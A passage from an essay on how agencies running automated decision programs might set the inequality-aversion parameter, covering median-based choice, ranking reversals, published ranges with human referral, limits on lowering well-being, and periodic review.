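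The median is also harder to manipulate. If the person with ε = 10 claims ε = 100, the mean rises from 3.67 to 33.67, but the median stays at 0.5.

#### When the median is stable

A program that uses the median ε will often, but not always, choose what a majority would have voted for. It will do so if the ranking of any two options reverses at most once as ε rises. Suppose the person with the median ε prefers B to C, and the ranking of these two options reverses only at ε = 3.3, which is above the median. Everyone with a lower ε then also prefers B, and together with the median person they form a majority. No other option can therefore beat the median person's favourite in a vote, as long as people vote according to their own ε and not their own interests.

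People's preferred tax rates often follow the same order as their values of ε, the inequality-aversion parameter, so the person with the median ε also prefers the median tax rate. In the model in *Tax Salience* (2026), for example, the optimal tax rate rises with ε if taxpayers' awareness of the tax stays the same.

If the ranking of two options reverses twice as ε rises, a majority can oppose the option chosen using the median ε. For example, (20, 22, 90) ranks above (19, 45, 60) when ε is below about 0.4 or above about 8.6. If three people have ε values of 0.2, 2 and 10, a program using the median value, 2, picks (19, 45, 60), but two of the three would vote for (20, 22, 90). The person with the lowest ε prefers its higher total, and the person with the highest ε prefers its higher minimum. An agency that justifies its ε by appealing to the median voter should therefore check how many times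 the ranking reverses, and put the options themselves to a vote if it reverses more than once.

### Workable arrangements and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to publish the value together with the reasons for it. It also helps to publish what ε applies to, where the zero is, and whether the program averages over chance before or after it calculates the equivalent, since each of these can matter as much as ε. Publishing this information lets people object, but it also helps them cheat by misreporting their income. At an ε of 1.3, someone who hides half her income multiplies her weight by about 2.5, so the agency has to spend more on checking what people report.

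A government that can't defend a single number can publish a range and require the program to refer a decision to a person when the ranking of the options changes within that range. Suppose the range is 1 to 1.5, which Freeman and Groom consider plausible for income in the UK, and a project takes money from one group to benefit another with a quarter of the income. If the changes in income are small, the program can approve the project when the cost is less than four times the benefit, reject it when the cost is more than eight times the benefit, and refer anything in between to a person.

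If 2 per cent of a million decisions fall in between and each takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs about 3,300 hours of work, or roughly two full-time employees for a year. That is a small expense for decisions about housing or medical care, but applicants have to wait longer, and an agency short of staff will be tempted to narrow the range. Referral also doesn't catch a bad option that wins throughout the range. The plan that pushes a fourth person's life satisfaction to 0 passes at every ε from 0 to 0.48, so a program with that range would carry it out without human review.

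A separate limit could restrict how far the program may lower anyone's well-being. The limit could be the lowest level that survey respondents considered, and the program would refer any plan that put someone below it to human reviewers. Some of those plans will be worth carrying out, and the reviewers will have to make difficult decisions with little help from the formula.

Pairwise checks become impractical when a program can choose among millions of policies. Kim and colleagues instead compute a small set of policies so that, whatever ε someone prefers, at least one comes close to the highest possible equivalent. In the Indian health programme, two policies were enough to stay within about 2 per cent of it at every ε. Staff can compare how the policies treat people of different ages and levels of education, which is much easier than choosing an exponent. The main drawback is the computing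 power required. Finding a set of seven policies meant solving the optimization problem 69 times, although another method solved it only seven times and stayed within 1 per cent. Staff also still have to choose a policy from the set, because two policies with nearly equal scores can favour very different groups.

Some decisions are too important to be made using a standard value. For the largest and most complex public projects, Freeman and Groom recommend a detailed welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. The same rule would make sense for an AI system, which could rank routine grants by itself but only advise on whether to close a hospital.

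A government should set a date for reviewing whatever value it chooses. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing the numbers behind the discount rate at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially. They would leave the underlying framework alone unless research advances significantly. Five years is probably too long for a program that makes thousands of decisions a day, so an early review could also begin when the share of referred decisions rises sharply or when an update changes how the program searches. Reviews take up experts' time and give lobbyists a date to prepare for. When the value changes, two people in the same position can also get different decisions because one applied a week earlier.
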